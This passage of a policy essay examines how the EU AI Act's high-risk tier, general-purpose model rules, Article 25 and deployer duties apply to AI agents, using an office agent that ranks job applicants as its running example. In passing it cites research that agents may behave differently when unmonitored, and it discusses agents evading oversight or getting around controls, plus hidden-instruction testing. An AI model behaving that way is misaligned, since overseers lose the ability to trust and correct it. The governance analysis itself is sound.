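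Fina's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework* outlines one such method, which scores each risk by how it relates to an agent's autonomy, its real-world impact, the complexity of its goals and the breadth of its skills. In Fina's example, the risk that users become emotionally attached to a simulated companion falls from high to medium after measures such as limits on the depth of the relationship. Fina offers no evidence that the scores predict harm. The method also begins by documenting the agent's intended use, so it doesn't avoid the problem of purpose.

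Technical standards would be a less radical remedy. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards for high-risk systems to address agents explicitly, especially on human oversight, data that an agent collects continuously, and accuracy and robustness in open-ended tasks. Oversight is difficult because Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, and an agent that has already placed an order or made a payment may have no safe state to return to. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standards cover some of the risks of agents but leave gaps where agents delegate to each other, build up memory across sessions or find new tools while running.

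Standards can help most where they limit what an agent can do. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises email. It needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything, and the software should block sending and deleting regardless of the model's instructions. A rule like this makes the setting more closed and the assessment easier. But a standard can't supply a measure of accuracy for housing decisions if nobody has one, and it can't change the role of intended purpose in Article 6.

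Some proposals would no longer base regulation on the product. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight must change fundamentally because agents can plan and act across separate systems. Gardhouse and colleagues point to recent laws in California and New York that base the heavier duties on characteristics of the developer. These laws avoid classifying each agent by its use, but they apply only to large developers, so they could miss a dangerous agent from a small company.

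Faroldi's most ambitious proposal is to address legal rules to the agent itself. The law governs people by telling them what they must and must not do and holding them accountable, rather than by stating their intended purpose and listing their foreseeable misuses. Faroldi argues that this is possible because people respond to reasons, behave too unpredictably for physical restraints alone, and have minds that others can't inspect. Sufficiently general AI agents would meet the same conditions, so Faroldi proposes that developers build agents that treat legal rules as reasons for action and don't merely weigh the penalties for breaking them.

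The weak point is responsiveness to reasons, which Faroldi says agents have "by construction if properly designed", but whether anyone can design them that way is an open question. The opacity of agents makes the question harder to settle, and Faroldi accepts that observers can't reliably distinguish an agent that accepts a norm from one that merely complies. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. Nannini and colleagues conclude from similar evidence that oversight should rest on external constraints as well as on instructions to the model.

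Accountability is also a problem because an agent has no money of its own to compensate anyone. Faroldi suggests compulsory insurance and backstop liability for developers, so companies would pay for the harm. For now, Faroldi asks the Commission only to study when legal duties could meaningfully apply to an agent and which institutions that would require.

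## Do the rules for general-purpose models and the duties of deployers fill the gap?

Outside the high-risk tier, the Act places separate duties on the developer of the model inside an agent, and it may also place duties on the customer who decides what to use the agent for. If these duties cover the risks that the tier misses, it matters less that an agent's purpose is hard to state. The careful version of the office agent is a good test. Its provider excludes every Annex III use in all its materials, so the agent is probably not high-risk, but an employer can still tell it to rank applicants.

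### Rules without an intended purpose

Lawmakers created the model rules because they ran into the same problem while negotiating the 2021 proposal. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act* explains that regulators noticed that some AI systems, such as ChatGPT, have no particular intended purpose but could still cause large-scale harm. After intense debate, they decided to regulate general-purpose AI at the level of the model.

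Providers of general-purpose models must generally document their models and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. The software company can therefore expect this information from the model's developer, whatever uses it sells the office agent for.

Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) of that annex includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to, and the European Commission says such factors "can be decisive". A model trained with less computation could therefore enter the class because it works well as an agent. But the designation concerns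 the model, so it doesn't depend on which mailboxes or databases an employer later connects.

Providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and they can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to the models, not to AI systems. But its signatories accept that their risk assessment should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture and other software into which companies may integrate the model. For a model sold to agent builders, that presumably means testing it with tools and not only as a chatbot. The Code also lists sources of risk typical of agents. Faroldi mentions long-horizon planning, the ability to evade human oversight, and "lawlessness", meaning a tendency to act without reasonable regard for legal duties.

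Signatories must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Unfair ranking of job applicants isn't one of them. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which Article 3(65) defines to include effects on fundamental rights. If thousands of employers relied on the same biased model, the scale might be large enough. However, the risk must also be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and much simpler CV filters can discriminate too. A provider could therefore plausibly conclude that hiring bias is not a systemic risk. Even if it decided otherwise, it would work on the model's general behaviour, and nobody would have to check how the office agent ranked applicants for a particular job.

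### Duties along the whole chain

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, argued in its June 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve* that the Act's layers should work together. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presented a draft of the report two months earlier. Staes-Polet describes an agent as a general-purpose model with added "scaffolding", such as access to external tools. The model rules and the high-risk rules can therefore both apply, and each company or person in the chain should do what its expertise and resources allow.

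For example, the model provider would map the general ways an agent could cause harm. The system provider would turn these into specific scenarios, and the deployer's task would be closer to filling in a form. Staes-Polet gives model providers particular responsibility because they have the most resources and technical expertise. The podcast The Digital Transformation Playbook describes a similar division in the published report and notes that the Act was not designed specifically for agents.

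This division makes sense for a high-risk agent. For the office agent, the model's developer could test whether instructions hidden in a document can mislead the model, and the software company could repeat the test with real mailboxes and CVs. But Staes-Polet calls it an open question whether an agent qualifies as high-risk, and if it doesn't, the Act requires very little of the software company or the employer.

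A year later, Gardhouse and Oueslati, two of Staes-Polet's colleagues at The Future Society, were more critical. They argue that only model providers must address misuse such as cyberattacks, while agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties. This is about right for agents that are not high-risk, but providers of high-risk agents must also manage reasonably foreseeable misuse. Gardhouse and Oueslati also want the AI Office to explain what "foreseeable" integration into agents requires of model providers. The Code recognises that several agents can cause harm together even when no single output is harmful, but they say it leaves open whether model providers bear any responsibility for this.

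Information can also get lost between model providers and the companies that use their models. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) points out that providers of models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them after release. These providers and the companies that use their models also don't have to tell each other about serious incidents. If the office agent ran on such a model and began leaking personnel files, the model's provider and other companies with agents built on the same model might never find out.

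### Can model providers foresee the harm?

Faroldi has a more basic objection to the rules for general-purpose models. These rules do not depend on an intended purpose, but their definition of systemic risk still refers to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Faroldi concludes that providers must still list a model's harms before release, even though its possible behaviour is open-ended.

Faroldi adds that the Code's remedies come from product safety. They include cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse certain requests. These measures can work for a system that answers a question and then stops, but an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Filters are also a poor defence against loss of control, because the danger is that the agent gets around its controls.

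The point about foresight goes too far. The definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so providers can't ignore a harm just because nobody predicted it. Their work also continues after release. The *Safety and Security Chapter* treats evaluation as part of a model's entire lifecycle, and CERRE notes that providers of models with systemic risk must monitor them on the market and report serious incidents. The Code's possible mitigations also include techniques for making groups of agents safer, such as tools for monitoring incidents.

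The point about filters is harder to answer. A developer could monitor whole sessions instead of single outputs, but it often can't see the context the agent works in. It may see a request to compare five texts without knowing that they are job applications or that a recruiter will follow the result. Faroldi wants the next version of the Code to require or encourage tests of whole sequences of actions and checks that an agent's goals don't drift. These measures would make models safer to build on, but the developer still wouldn't know what each employer uses its agent for.

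### When does a customer become the provider?

Article 25 deals with customers who put a system to a new use. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Under paragraph 1(c), a deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The paragraph expressly includes general-purpose systems.

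When a manager tells the office agent to rank applicants, the software stays the same. Paragraph 1(c) could still apply, because changes to the system itself come under paragraph 1(b). There is also a practical reason to count the instruction as a change of purpose. Otherwise, no one has the duties that the Act attaches to ranking applicants, because the software company has excluded hiring and the employer is using a system that isn't high-risk.

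On the other hand, the provider sets the intended purpose, and a manager's instruction doesn't change the provider's intentions or its manual. The Act also has a separate term, misuse, for use outside the intended purpose. And it would be odd if a single sentence typed by a manager obliged the employer to carry out a conformity assessment and affix a CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements.

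BSA takes the first view. It says that "any use" of a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose by a downstream actor modifies the intended purpose, so whoever chooses that use must be responsible. This suits BSA's members, who sell such systems, but it also leaves no gap. However, it helps them only if the system wasn't already high-risk, and under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, a company that sells its agent for any task is already the provider of a high-risk system.

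Taken literally, "any use" would also include a parent who asks an agent to compare applicants for a babysitting job. This use is personal, so the parent isn't a deployer and has none of a deployer's duties. It would make little sense to give the parent a provider's much heavier duties, even though Article 25 also mentions any "other third-party".

A better reading is that the employer becomes the provider when it makes hiring one of the agent's regular uses, for example by connecting the agent to its applicant database or telling recruiters to use it. The employer has then given the agent a new purpose, and there will be evidence of it. A single request by a manager who ignores company policy would be misuse. Under this reading, however, an employer could avoid becoming the provider by quietly leaving the matter to individual managers, and applicants would have less protection from one-off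 rankings.

CDT Europe has asked the Commission to clarify when a deployer takes on the provider's responsibilities. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification. A 2025 document published by the Council of the EU lists separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain as in preparation.

### What the employer can ask for

If the employer becomes the provider, the software company is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still cooperate with the employer. The Digital Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, now specifies what this cooperation includes. Where relevant, the company must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

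But the company has none of these duties if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. If it follows paragraph 12, it will have said nearly this in its manual, on its website and in its contracts. The statements that keep its agent out of the high-risk tier therefore also free it from having to help a customer who ignores them.

The employer would then need a risk management system, a quality management system, technical documentation and a declared level of accuracy for an agent that another company built and tested. It could hardly meet these requirements without that company's records. In practice, the Act would bar the employer from using the agent for hiring, although no article explicitly prohibits it. That seems fair to an employer that has read the exclusion, but applicants benefit only if the employer obeys the rule or an authority discovers that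 it hasn't.

Article 25(4), the rule on written agreements with suppliers, might give the employer another way to get information. The exemption for clear exclusions applies only to paragraph 2, so an employer could argue that the software company must still cooperate as a supplier. A court would probably reject this argument because it would make the exemption almost worthless. The argument is stronger against the model's developer, but an ordinary employer has no contract with the developer and little power to demand one.

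### The deployer's duties

The employer's position is much easier if the software company sells the agent "for any business task". The agent is then high-risk under the draft guidelines, the company remains its provider, and the employer is only a deployer. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in a marked-up text of the law. The employer would have to:

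- follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the agent, stop using it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
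- inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using the agent at the workplace.

The employer would also have to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. These duties would give a rejected applicant some real protection, because someone at the employer would have the authority to overrule the ranking and there would be a record to examine after a complaint. However, a private employer would not have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, an omission that Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise.

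The duties of deployers in Article 26 apply only to high-risk systems. If the manual of an ordinary agent rules out hiring, an employer that ignores it may be in breach of contract, but it doesn't violate Article 26. These duties therefore can't make up for a classification that misses a risky use. They apply only if the agent was already high-risk or the employer made it high-risk under Article 25.

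Deployers of other systems have far fewer obligations under the Act. They must support their staff's AI literacy, and some have transparency duties. The Digital Omnibus makes clear that they don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy. Other laws still apply, and Nannini and colleagues include data protection law and the revised Product Liability Directive among those that matter for agents. A rejected applicant may therefore have rights whatever the agent's tier.

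Articles 25 and 26 will apply to Annex III systems only from December 2027. Until then, the model rules are the only part of this arrangement in force.

### Who supervises the agent?

Which authority supervises an agent depends on who built it. Under Article 75, as the Digital Omnibus amended it, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its general-purpose model. The exceptions include systems related to Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but not employment. So if a model developer sells its own office agent, the AI Office will supervise both the model and the agent, even when the agent is a recruitment tool.

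The office agent in the example comes from a software company that is separate from the model's developer. The AI Office supervises the developer, while a national market surveillance authority supervises the software company and the employer. If that authority investigates a complaint about a ranking, it may find that the cause lies in a model it doesn't supervise.

A national authority with well-founded reasons to suspect a violation can also ask the AI Office to examine an agent that the AI Office supervises. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. That is a long time for a job applicant waiting for a decision, but the AI Office is more likely than most national authorities to know the model.

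Article 75 does not make clear who supervises an employer that buys an agent directly from a model developer and turns it into a recruitment tool. Customers normally stay under national supervision, but the AI Office's competence extends to deployers that "are also the provider", and Article 25 may have made the employer a provider. The recitals of the EUR-Lex text mention only deployers in the same group as the provider, so the employer would probably remain under its national authority. Legislators are also unlikely to have wanted the AI Office to supervise every employer that ranks CVs with a general-purpose agent.
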